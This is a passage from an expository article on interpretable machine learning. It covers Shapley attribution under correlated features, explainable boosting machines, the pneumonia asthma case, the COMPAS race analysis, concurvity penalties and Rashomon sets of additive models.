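Conditional values do not have this property when features are correlated. Under the same decomposition, the rival's main effects become 2.01x1 and 1.97x2, and the remainder, 0.99x1 − 2.97x2, counts as an interaction even though the model has none. Shapley values split this remainder equally between the two features. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call such terms redundant interactions because they come from information that the features share. Synergistic interactions come from a real joint effect of the features. Enouen and Liu prove that conditional Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if the models have neither type, and that the values cannot be used to distinguish the two types.

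They propose a simple check, which is to train an additive model on the same data or on the black box's predictions. If it matches the black box, Shapley explanations can generally be trusted. If it falls well short, as in their experiment on classifying images of birds, the black box probably depends on interactions that Shapley values obscure. They also developed a way to train additive models that yields conditional Shapley values directly, without the usual slow computation.

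The check is useful for detecting synergy, but passing it isn't enough when features are correlated. An additive model can match the rival perfectly, yet the conditional Shapley value of x2 is still +0.98. Enouen and Liu's theorems explain this by showing that some additive models contain redundant interactions when features are correlated. For interventional values, Bordt and von Luxburg's result implies that a perfect match on every possible input would be enough. But an analyst can confirm the match only on the available data, and interventional values also depend on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

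### Impossibility theorems

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under collinearity no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, however carefully it is computed. In the two-feature example, 3x1 − x2 and its mirror image 3x2 − x1 have exactly the same error. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, so it changes if retraining switches between them. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong for one of the models or leave the features tied.

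Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a different problem, which arises even with a single fixed model. A user sees the attributions for one case and wants to infer how the prediction would respond if a feature changed slightly. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data.
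- Linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Interventional Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline case to the case being explained. By the theorem, no rule for reading the attributions of such a method can guarantee better results than random guessing. For example, if a rule correctly recognises one kind of behaviour at least 80 percent of the time in every model that has it, then in some models with the opposite behaviour it is correct at most 20 percent of the time.

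The proof relies on the attribution depending on a baseline as well as on the function's behaviour near the case. With a single feature, the attribution is the prediction for the case minus the average prediction elsewhere. We can make the function rise or fall near the case, then change it further away until the average gives any attribution we like. A milder version of this appears in the pneumonia model, where being under 50 contributes about −0.27 to the log odds. This means young patients have a lower risk than average, not that the risk falls as they get older. The rival has the same problem. Its interventional value for x2 is −1 at (1, 1) but +1 at (−1, −1), although the slope is −1 at both points.

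The theorem needs two premises. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, which it nearly always does. The class of possible models must also include functions that bend in the required way, as the class of neural networks of reasonable size does. Linear models do not satisfy this premise. If we know a model is linear, we can find the correct slope by dividing the value of −1 by the distance of x2 from its average.

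The guarantee is also only about the worst case over all models in the class, and training may rarely produce the models that cause it. The theorem concerns attributions for a single case, so it does not rule out learning a curve from many cases, as Bordt and von Luxburg do for additive models. Conditional Shapley values fall outside the theorem when features are correlated, because they break linearity, but the results in the table above are no reason to prefer them.

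Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved each feature by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. The test for direction used the sign and size of the attribution, and the age example shows that these are a poor guide to the slope. The result is therefore less surprising, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions in much the same way.

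Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model repeatedly. A question about several features at once can require many queries. For a group of ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a small response more than 90 percent of the time, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In the two-feature example, two queries are enough. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 at the point (1, 1) changes the true function's prediction from 2 to 2.1 and the rival's from 2 to 1.9. The new point is realistic, since a gap of 0.1 between the features is common in the data. With a neural network or a tree ensemble, an analyst would have to repeat this at many recorded cases, because the response can differ from one to the next.

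## What does a glass-box model show that a black box hides?

A glass-box model displays every relationship it has learned, including those that nobody thought to check. To examine a black box, an analyst must first choose a feature, a range of values and an explanation method. Researchers found some of the best-documented wrong relationships using the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and its immediate predecessor.

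### Fitting an EBM

An EBM is an additive model whose shape functions come from thousands of small decision trees, each of which uses a single feature. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of an open-source library, outlines the method, and Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, give the settings they used. For a yes-or-no outcome, the procedure is as follows:

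1. Divide the range of each feature into bins. Every case in a bin will get the same contribution from that feature.
2. Start with one prediction for everybody, the log odds of the outcome in the training data. If 10.86 percent of patients died, this is about −2.1.
3. Compute the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the current predictions. Fit a tree with at most three leaves to them, using only the first feature. The tree cuts the feature's range into up to three stretches and gives each a value.
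4. Multiply the tree's values by a learning rate of 0.01 and add them to the model.
5. Recompute the residuals and move on to the next feature. Once every feature has had a turn, start again, for up to 5,000 rounds. Stop early if accuracy on a separate validation set has not improved for 50 rounds.
6. Add up all the trees that used the same feature. The sum is one value per bin, and these values form the shape function.
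7. Freeze the shape functions, rank all possible pairs of features by how well each pair fits the remaining residuals, and boost the best pairs in rotation in the same way.
8. Shift every term so that it averages zero over the training data, and move the averages into the constant.

Step 7 ranks the pairs with a quick heuristic called FAST, according to Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The heuristic matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs, and the pneumonia model kept 10 of them.

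Practitioners also repeat the fit on random resamples of the training data and average the results, which is called bagging. This makes the curves less dependent on individual cases, and the spread between the fits provides error bars. Caruana and colleagues used 100 resamples for the pneumonia model and drew error bars of one standard deviation on each side.

### The plot is the model

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that the bins and the trees make every curve a step function. A step function can be stored as a table with one number per bin. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies EBMs to storm clouds in satellite images, describes each function as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per term, adds the numbers to the constant and converts the total into a probability.

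Hsiao and colleagues work through a made-up example with two features and a constant of 0. The curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and the pair term contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.02, or a probability of 50.5 percent. They print the total as −0.02 and therefore predict the wrong class, but any reader can find the error by adding the three contributions.

An EBM's plots contain the same numbers as its tables, so they have no approximation error, unlike the additive student models that Tan and colleagues distilled from neural networks. The plots also don't depend on a choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values, or on querying the model in regions with no data. A reader still has to look at the pair terms, which can contain part of a feature's main effect unless someone has purified them. The plots are exact only as a description of the model, since other fitting methods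 can produce different curves from the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a method's inductive bias plays a crucial role in what an additive model learns.

### Why rotation spreads credit

The two-feature example, with a correlation of 0.99, shows what the low learning rate and the rotation do. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each tree fits the best straight line instead of a few steps.

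Suppose the true function is x1 + x2 and the two features are almost perfectly correlated. With a learning rate of 1, the first tree would give x1 a weight of 1.99, leaving only 0.02 for x2. Reversing the order of the features would reverse the result. With a learning rate of 0.01, x1 gets 0.0199 in the first round and x2 gets 0.0197. Each step fits only a small part of the shared signal, so the order hardly matters and the two weights grow together towards 1.

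If the true function is 2x1, the rotation at first gives both features nearly equal weights, and a limit of 5,000 rounds is too low to separate them. After about 230 rounds, each further round lowers the mean squared error by only about 0.000004. After 5,000 rounds the model would be 1.39x1 + 0.61x2, and the weight on x2 would take about 23,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. Early stopping could end training well before that, since real trees also begin to fit noise.

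According to InterpretML's documentation, the rotation mitigates the effects of collinearity. That is fair if it means that the curves no longer depend on feature order and that large opposite weights like those in 3x1 − x2 are unlikely to arise by accident. But the rotation doesn't reveal how the effect is really divided among correlated features.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate models, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On one dataset, the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset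 that Caruana and colleagues used again in 2015, the networks' lead was about 0.02.

The project also tested a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often directly to intensive care. They did better than other patients because of that care, which they would have lost if a hospital had used the prediction to send them home.

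The project rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns they could not see. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and a network would then have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

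Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to the records of the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 46 single-feature curves and 10 pairwise terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the same kind of model without pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. These gaps are small. With roughly 470 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, although comparing models on the same patients is more precise. The results support the claim that the readable model lost no accuracy here, but not that it was more accurate. Part of its lead over logistic regression came from the shapes of the curves. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up for logistic regression,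 its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana later added heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of three of these effects in pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals, apparently the same data. Asthma lowers the predicted odds of death by 20 percent, chronic lung disease by 18 percent and a history of chest pain by more than 30 percent. For a patient who would otherwise have a 10 percent risk, asthma lowers the prediction to about 8 percent, roughly the same reduction as being under 50.

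These terms are correct for some users. Caruana points out that an insurer who needs to predict how many patients will die should want the model to assign a lower risk to patients with asthma, because future patients with asthma will presumably get the same fast care.

### What the asthma rule proves

The asthma rule, often the first example people give of a wrong relationship in a black box, reflects a missing feature rather than correlated features offsetting each other. The rule compared patients with asthma to patients in general and used no other feature, so no second feature could have compensated for an error in it. The pattern was true of the records, but none of the 46 features describes treatment, so the model attributed the benefit of unrecorded care to asthma. Weld and Bansal likewise note that leaving out an important feature can give any learning system an unintuitive relationship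 for a correlated one. They expect that adding a feature for recent visits to a lung specialist would probably reverse the sign on asthma.

For the same reason, these data can't confirm the doctors' explanation. It is plausible and comes from people who knew how hospitals treated such patients, but testing it would require comparing patients with and without asthma who received equal care.

Caruana and colleagues only suspect that early and aggressive care explains the lower predicted risk for chronic lung disease and chest pain. The model's other features could also contribute. For example, the model includes the number of diseases each patient has. If that number includes chronic lung disease, the term for lung disease compares patients with the same number of diseases, so a negative value could mean only that lung disease is less deadly than the disease a patient would typically have instead.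 A first check would be to compare the raw death rates of patients with and without chronic lung disease.

The case is also weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", and in his 2017 account Caruana is "pretty sure" that they had. Neither account mentions a test, although it would have been easy to change the asthma entry in each patient's record, leave everything else alone, and see whether the predicted risk fell. The inference is reasonable, because the pattern was strong enough for three simpler methods to find. But a network could have spread part of the effect over related features such as wheezing, and nobody has reported how much of it depended on the asthma feature itself.

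The case shows how a readable model changes the search for problems. In the 1990s, the researchers learned about asthma because it happened to appear in a rule. In 2015, they could go through all 56 terms and find problems that had not appeared in any rule.

### Values coded as zero

Some of the oddities in the pneumonia curves come from the way hospitals filled in the records. Most patients have a recorded blood urea nitrogen level of 0, a code for "not measured or assumed normal". The model lowers its risk estimate for these patients. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing value suggests lower risk.

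Heart rate is a more dangerous case. The records contain no heart rates in the normal range, apparently because hospitals entered those as 0 too. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the value is 0 for 91 percent of patients, and that the EBM gives them a contribution of −0.04. Between 38 and 125 beats a minute, where the records have no values, the model gives +0.22, because the trees carry over the high risk from the very slow and very fast rates on either side. If a hospital with automatic monitors used this model and entered a healthy rate of 70, the predicted odds of death would be about 30 percent higher than with the code 0.

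A test set drawn from the same records could not reveal the false elevated risk at healthy heart rates, because it would contain no patients with those heart rates. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make similar predictions there, because most models fill a gap by interpolating between its edges. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. A histogram of heart rates would also have shown the gap, but only if someone had drawn one and questioned it. A glass-box model's graph shows a flat stretch of elevated risk at healthy heart rates, which looks wrong at first sight.

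Chen and colleagues also used this kind of reading to test whether values are missing completely at random. The analyst gives missing entries a unique code, such as −5, so that they fall in a separate bin. If the values are missing completely at random, patients with missing values are like everyone else, and the bin's contribution should be close to zero, the average of the curve. The test divides the contribution by its standard error and flags the feature if the result is too large to be chance.

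The test was tried on intensive-care records with patients' ages deleted, using 200 datasets for each kind of deletion. When 20 or 30 percent of the ages were deleted at random, the test raised a false alarm in 0.5 percent of datasets, compared with 5.5 to 7 percent for Little's test, a standard method. When 10 percent were deleted at random, it raised a false alarm in 8 percent of datasets, compared with 3.5 percent for Little's test. When the deletions depended on the other features, it detected this in about 90 percent of datasets, while Little's test detected it in all of them. The model's additive structure may have contributed to the missed cases. If patients with missing ages differ only in their other features, the curves for those features can account for the difference and leave little effect in the missing-value bin.

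### Treatment thresholds

Caruana advises readers of such plots to beware of jumps at round numbers, which he thinks almost always result from human behaviour or policy. Lengerich and colleagues explain how medical treatment can produce them. Suppose a patient's log odds of death without treatment rise by 0.5 for each unit of some blood measurement, from −3 at level 2 to −1 at level 6. Doctors give a treatment that lowers the log odds by 1, but only from level 5 upwards. Just below 5, patients have an 18 percent risk. At 5, the risk drops to 8 percent, the same as for untreated patients at level 3. A model trained on the records will predict a lower risk at level 5 than at level 4, although the disease is worse at level 5.

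If doctors follow the threshold strictly, the curve has a sudden drop. If they follow it loosely, it has a peak and then a gradual decline. Lengerich and colleagues search for both patterns automatically. They replace each step in an EBM curve in turn with a short straight line and check how much worse the curve then fits the recorded deaths. They also look for places where the curve changes direction, but keep only peaks, because a dip in the middle usually marks the healthy range. They prefer trees to smooth methods such as splines, which can miss the jumps.

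Three releases of the MIMIC intensive-care records, all from one hospital, cover 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. In all three, the risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above its healthy range, but falls again from 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the latest release, which includes treatments, doctors start giving more water and electrolytes at about the level where the risk starts to fall. The risk is also highest when creatinine, a waste product that indicates kidney trouble, is moderately raised, at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre, and is much lower above that range. The use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6.

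This is better evidence than the pneumonia records could provide, because the data include the treatment that supposedly causes the pattern, but it is still observational. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would have to establish the causal link, and that sparse data may cause some of the jumps.

Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both rise when the kidneys fail, so a model can shift some of the effect from one to the other, which could also explain part of the kidney results. Lengerich and colleagues report that the curve for blood urea nitrogen was steep in the oldest release and much flatter in later ones, which they attribute to better practice. The odd shape of the creatinine curve became stronger over the later releases. Better treatment could have caused both changes, but so could a different division of the same risk between the two curves. Plotting the sum of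 the two contributions for typical patients in each release would help distinguish these explanations.

### Groundwater in Christchurch

Hsiao and colleagues found similar faults outside medicine. They studied lateral spreading, in which wet soil loses its strength during an earthquake and slides sideways. Their data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake, including 3,055 where the ground had spread. The five features were groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. The readable model, an EBM, was right for 80 percent of test sites, compared with 82 percent for a random forest and 84 percent for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees.

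Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, because more of the soil is wet. The EBM's curve mostly follows this pattern, but it turns negative where the water is less than 0.7 metres down. The training data had 21 such sites, and the ground had spread at only 2 of them. A pair term has a similar fault, contributing −0.7 where groundwater is shallow and shaking is strong. The ground had spread at only 2 of the 35 training sites with those conditions.

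Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a missing feature, such as soil type, kept these 21 sites stable. If the sites were independent, chance alone would be unlikely to explain their stability, since about 42 percent of all sites had spread. But neighbouring sites share the same ground, so the 21 sites may amount to only a few separate places. Such a fault can also produce a correct answer. One test site lay 90 metres from the river and shook hard, yet the ground did not spread. The EBM predicted this correctly mainly because the pair term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7, which cuts the odds of spreading by a factor of about 40. According to the physics, that term should have been positive.

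Hsiao and colleagues write that similar compensation can occur in black boxes but cannot be observed directly there. However, their own Shapley values for the random forest and XGBoost showed strong shaking lowering the predicted chance of spreading in both models, so an analyst could have discovered the wrong relationship for shaking without a glass-box model. The EBM's advantage is that its plots show exactly where each error begins and how large it is, which led them to the 21 sites.

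### Pair terms simple enough to check

Even a fully visible model can be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had 4,456 terms. To make it manageable, they sorted the terms by their contribution to one patient's prediction at a time. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. This method explains individual predictions well, but it would miss a fault that affects only patients whose predictions nobody checks.

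Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to the terms themselves. The pair plots of an EBM often have irregular contours and sharp local bumps, which a specialist can hardly compare with what is known about the subject. A bivariate additive model (BAM) therefore restricts every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. In its simplest form, a term is

f = a·exp(−d²/2)

where a is the height, negative for a valley, and d is the distance from the centre, measured in units of the hill's width. The hill can be tilted, and its width can differ in each of four directions. Eight numbers describe the whole term.

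Training also chooses which features each term uses. At first, each term uses weighted mixtures of all the features, and training gradually pushes each mixture towards a single feature. It then fixes these choices and refines the hills. Because the result depends on the random starting point, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

The table compares a 15-term BAM with EBMs and with linear or logistic regression. It gives the typical prediction error for the first three datasets (lower is better) and AUC for the others (higher is better).

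| Dataset | Linear or logistic | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

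Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard additive models. This overstates its accuracy on house prices, wine and income, where it is clearly behind the EBM without pairs, and on diabetes it does no better than logistic regression. BAM is far ahead on bicycle rentals, presumably because demand depends on combinations such as the hour and the type of day. For the bicycle data, the EBM with pairs has 78 plots to inspect at the library's default of five pairs per feature, while BAM has 15.

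A smaller BAM for survival on the Titanic has three terms. One raises the chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in third class, and the last raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. Koike compares the first two with historical accounts, and they match. BAM is meant to allow this kind of check, but these plots are the only evidence that it is easier to audit, since Koike did not test it on readers.

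A BAM's simplicity makes flaws in the data harder to find. A smooth hill cannot reproduce a sudden drop at a sodium level of 150 or a flat stretch between two heart rates, so a BAM would blur the irregularities that exposed treatment thresholds and missing values. It also doesn't remove the problem of correlated features. The Titanic model splits the effect of sex between two terms, and in a larger model a hill in one term could cancel out a valley in another. Koike leaves concurvity between the terms to future work.

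## When do glass-box models mislead too?

A glass-box model shows exactly how it has divided an effect among correlated features, but another division may fit the data equally well, and the reader sees only one set of curves. When Di Cecco fitted Californian house prices in several ways, most of the curves agreed. But Chang and colleagues compared more algorithms on more datasets and found that equally accurate additive models could show very different relationships between the features and the outcome.

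### Nine ways to fit an additive model

The study used nine algorithms, all without pair terms, on ten datasets ranging from 457 heart patients to 284,807 fraud-detection records. The algorithms included the standard EBM, which cycles through the features, and a greedy EBM, in which each new tree uses whichever feature reduces the error most. Two more were versions of XGBoost with single-split trees. The others were splines, logistic regression, two crude baselines and the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which penalises jumps between neighbouring values and so produces flat stretches.

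The table gives averages for six of the nine.

| Algorithm | AUC | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (rotating) | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| EBM (greedy) | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| XGBoost, single splits | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

Feature sparsity means that a model relies on few features. To measure it, Chang and colleagues start with only a trained model's constant and add back one term at a time, always choosing the term that reduces error most. Feature density is the area under the resulting error curve. It is near 0 if the first few terms provide all the improvement and near 50 if the terms contribute about equally.

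Data fidelity means a model captures the real patterns in the data. Nobody knows the true patterns in the ten datasets, so Chang and colleagues first measured statistical bias instead. They trained five models on random halves of the training data, averaged their predictions and measured the error of the average, which removes much of the error due to chance. This measure can't detect errors that offset each other. In the two-feature example, an algorithm that always returned the rival model, 3x1 − x2, would have a bias of only 0.08.

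Their second test compares the curves themselves. They kept the real features of six datasets but replaced the outcomes with the predictions of an additive model whose curves they knew. They did this with five kinds of additive model and scored each algorithm from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The table shows each algorithm's lowest score over the five kinds, averaged over the datasets. Algorithms tended to do best when the true curves came from the same algorithm, with splines recovering smooth curves and FLAM recovering flat ones. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the true curves can't tell which algorithm has this advantage.

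In intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. But when they generated the outcomes from a smooth spline curve in the same test, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The dips alone are therefore weak evidence of treatment thresholds, though the original data may still contain real ones.

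Smooth models make the opposite mistake. Doctors often don't measure the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM both show a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline can't change that sharply, so it spreads the drop over values from about 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk of patients whose ratios really were in that range.

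### Race in the COMPAS data

Disagreement between glass-box models matters most when someone uses their curves to audit a dataset for bias. Chang and colleagues fitted models that predict reoffending from six features, including race, sex and length of stay, using data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The rotating EBM shows a clear effect of race, and the greedy EBM shows almost none. Of FLAM and the spline, one shows no effect of length of stay and the other shows a strong effect.

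The two EBMs are almost equally accurate, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. Cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually happened, is 0.586 for the rotating EBM and 0.589 for the greedy one. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 55.7 and 55.5 percent for the actual outcome. The greedy model has a slightly higher AUC, at 0.745 against 0.743.

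Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the algorithms choose features. Race has a modest influence compared with other features, some of which are correlated with it. A greedy algorithm keeps choosing the stronger features and may stop before it uses race, while an algorithm that rotates through the features uses race in every round. An auditor who saw only the greedy model might conclude that the records contain no racial disparity, although other features could be capturing it.

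They also compared the losses for each group and retrained the rotating EBM without race.

| Group | People | Rotating EBM | Greedy EBM | Rotating EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.587 |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.591 |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.579 |

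Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to small groups. Their most striking result is the greedy model's 6 percent higher loss for Asian defendants, but that group has only 31 people. If the losses are averages over all 31, the total difference is about 0.9, which the greedy model would produce by giving one defendant's actual outcome 40 percent of the probability that the rotating model gave it. For the 11 Native American defendants, the greedy model has the lower loss, but removing sex from the rotating EBM brings its loss 3 percent below the greedy model's. Because the results for these small groups vary this much for no obvious reason, they are probably mostly noise. For Black and white defendants, where the samples are large, the two EBMs differ by less than 1 percent.

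Census data on income have larger groups. In these data, the greedy EBM's loss is 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race is recorded as "other". But its loss is also 5 percent higher overall, so the gap is partly because the model is worse, which an ordinary accuracy test would have caught.

The COMPAS curves are better evidence than the subgroup losses. They show that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about whether race matters. They don't show which model is right, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which is closer to the causal truth.

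### A penalty on correlated terms

Siems and colleagues tried to make the choice less arbitrary by changing what training optimises. For an additive model with p features, their concurvity penalty is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of two features, taken over all pairs:

R = 2/(p(p − 1)) × sum over pairs of |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|

Training then minimises the prediction loss plus λR, where the analyst chooses λ. The penalty applies to any additive model that gradient descent can train, such as a neural additive model.

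Uncorrelated terms can't cancel exactly, because the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If the terms add up to a constant, the total variance is zero, so each term must be constant too. This rules out hidden cancellation among the terms, but it doesn't determine which of several uncorrelated solutions the model should use.

In the two-feature example, the correlation between the two curves' contributions is 0.99 or −0.99 as long as both curves are straight lines, whatever their weights. The penalty is therefore the same for x1 + x2 and 3x1 − x2. The only way to reduce it without bending the curves is to drop a feature. Dropping x2 raises the mean squared error by 0.02 and removes a penalty of 0.99λ, so it lowers the total loss whenever λ is above about 0.02. The resulting model is close to 2x1, or to 2x2 if x1 is dropped instead. Either model avoids the wrong sign but loses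 one of the two true effects.

The penalty preserves a real difference between the features better than ridge regression does. If the outcome is 10(x1 − x2) plus noise, dropping either feature raises the error from 1.00 to 2.99, so both stay in the model unless λ is above about 2. A ridge penalty of only 0.1 removed most of that effect.

Siems and colleagues' penalty worked most clearly on the daily and weekly cycles whose wiggles cancelled. It brought the correlation between the two fitted cycles from −0.64 to almost zero without worsening the model's fit. Separating them was correct here because the true cycles were separate.

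On Californian house-price data, the penalty reduced the average correlation between terms from about 0.2 to 0.05, but the typical test error rose by 10 percent, from about 58,000 to 64,000 dollars. Squared error rose by about 22 percent, compared with only 8 percent for the rival model in the two-feature example. The penalty can therefore reduce accuracy more than the fault it removes does. Siems and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against concurvity for many values of the penalty strength λ before choosing one.

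The curves for households and population had largely cancelled each other, and the penalty flattened both. Siems and colleagues count this as an improvement. But an additive model would also learn opposite curves for these two features if prices depended on the number of people per household. In that case the penalty removed a real effect, which might account for some of the lost accuracy.

### The objection to uncorrelated terms

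Siems and colleagues state in an early version of their paper that, of two additive models that predict similarly well, the one with lower concurvity is generally preferable. By that rule, 2x1 would be preferable to x1 + x2 even when x1 + x2 is the true function. The features' true contributions can be correlated, and forcing the fitted contributions to be less correlated then divides credit incorrectly between the features.

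Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) raise a related objection in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. If two features are identical, the penalised model picks one arbitrarily, and a reader may mistake the choice for a finding. Siems and colleagues' own results show signs of this. They trained the Californian model from 60 random starting points. With the penalty, the importance scores for correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude fell into two separate clusters, apparently because which feature got the credit depended on the starting point. Neither coordinate is redundant, since locating a district requires both.

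Zhang and colleagues also used simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three features, one of which is close to the square of a fourth. Replacing that feature with the fourth raised the typical test error only from 0.528 to 0.539, which is similar to the variation of about 0.01 between random starts. Someone who selected features by accuracy could therefore easily choose the wrong set.

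Siems and colleagues had already published a partial answer. In a simulation where only x1 affects the outcome and its correlation with x2 is 0.9, the penalised models selected x1 more often than x2. They also tested models on the simulated data that Zhang and colleagues later used. The three features that directly affect the outcome ranked highest with the penalty, but not without it. The margin was small, with an importance of 0.088 for the third feature and 0.070 for the fourth. These results show that the penalty can help models select the right features when some features have no direct effect, but they don't answer the objection for cases where two correlated features both have one.

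Zhang and colleagues' other counterexample is less convincing. They take the function min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2 and treat the downward slopes as the true individual effects. But the minimum of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the same function equals

0.4x1 + 0.4x2 − |x1 − x2|/2

and both features slope upward. The downward slopes come from leaving main effects inside the interaction, which is what purification corrects. The example does support a narrower point, that contributions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in a nonlinear way. Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty that also measures nonlinear dependence, but such a penalty would be just as wrong when the true contributions depend on each other.

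### Showing every good curve

Instead of looking for a better rule for picking one model, an analyst can report the whole Rashomon set. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, do this for additive models whose curves are step functions. Membership of the set depends on a total loss with three parts: the prediction loss, a penalty on the squared size of the contributions and a penalty on the number of steps. The method works as follows:

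1. Fit a sparse model and fix the places where its curves can jump.
2. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of good models with those jumps. Each point in the ellipsoid is a complete set of step heights.
3. To include simpler models, force neighbouring steps to have equal heights. This cuts a slice through the ellipsoid, which is a smaller ellipsoid that a formula gives directly, without refitting.
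4. Search the ellipsoids for the model with the highest or lowest importance for a feature, or draw models from them at random.

In the two-feature example, the set is an ellipse in the plane of the two weights. It is 14 times as long as it is wide, and its long axis runs in the direction that shifts weight from one feature to the other. A plot of curves from this set would show some lines for x2 sloping upward and others downward, so a reader would see that the data don't determine the sign of x2's effect.

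Random draws from the good models can also test a jump. If the dip in risk at a blood pressure of 175 appears in only some of the models drawn, the data don't require it. If it appears in all of them, it isn't an accident of one fit, but the draws can't show whether treatment caused it.

The range depends on the penalties as well as the data. Without a penalty on the size of the weights, a margin of 0.1 allowed any weight on x1 from −1.24 to 3.24. Adding the earlier ridge penalty of 0.1 to the loss, with the same margin, shrinks the range to between 0.26 and 1.64. Every model in the set now has the right sign, but only because the penalty excludes models like 3x1 − x2 that predict almost as well. Anyone who reads the range as a summary of the evidence needs to know how strong the penalty was.

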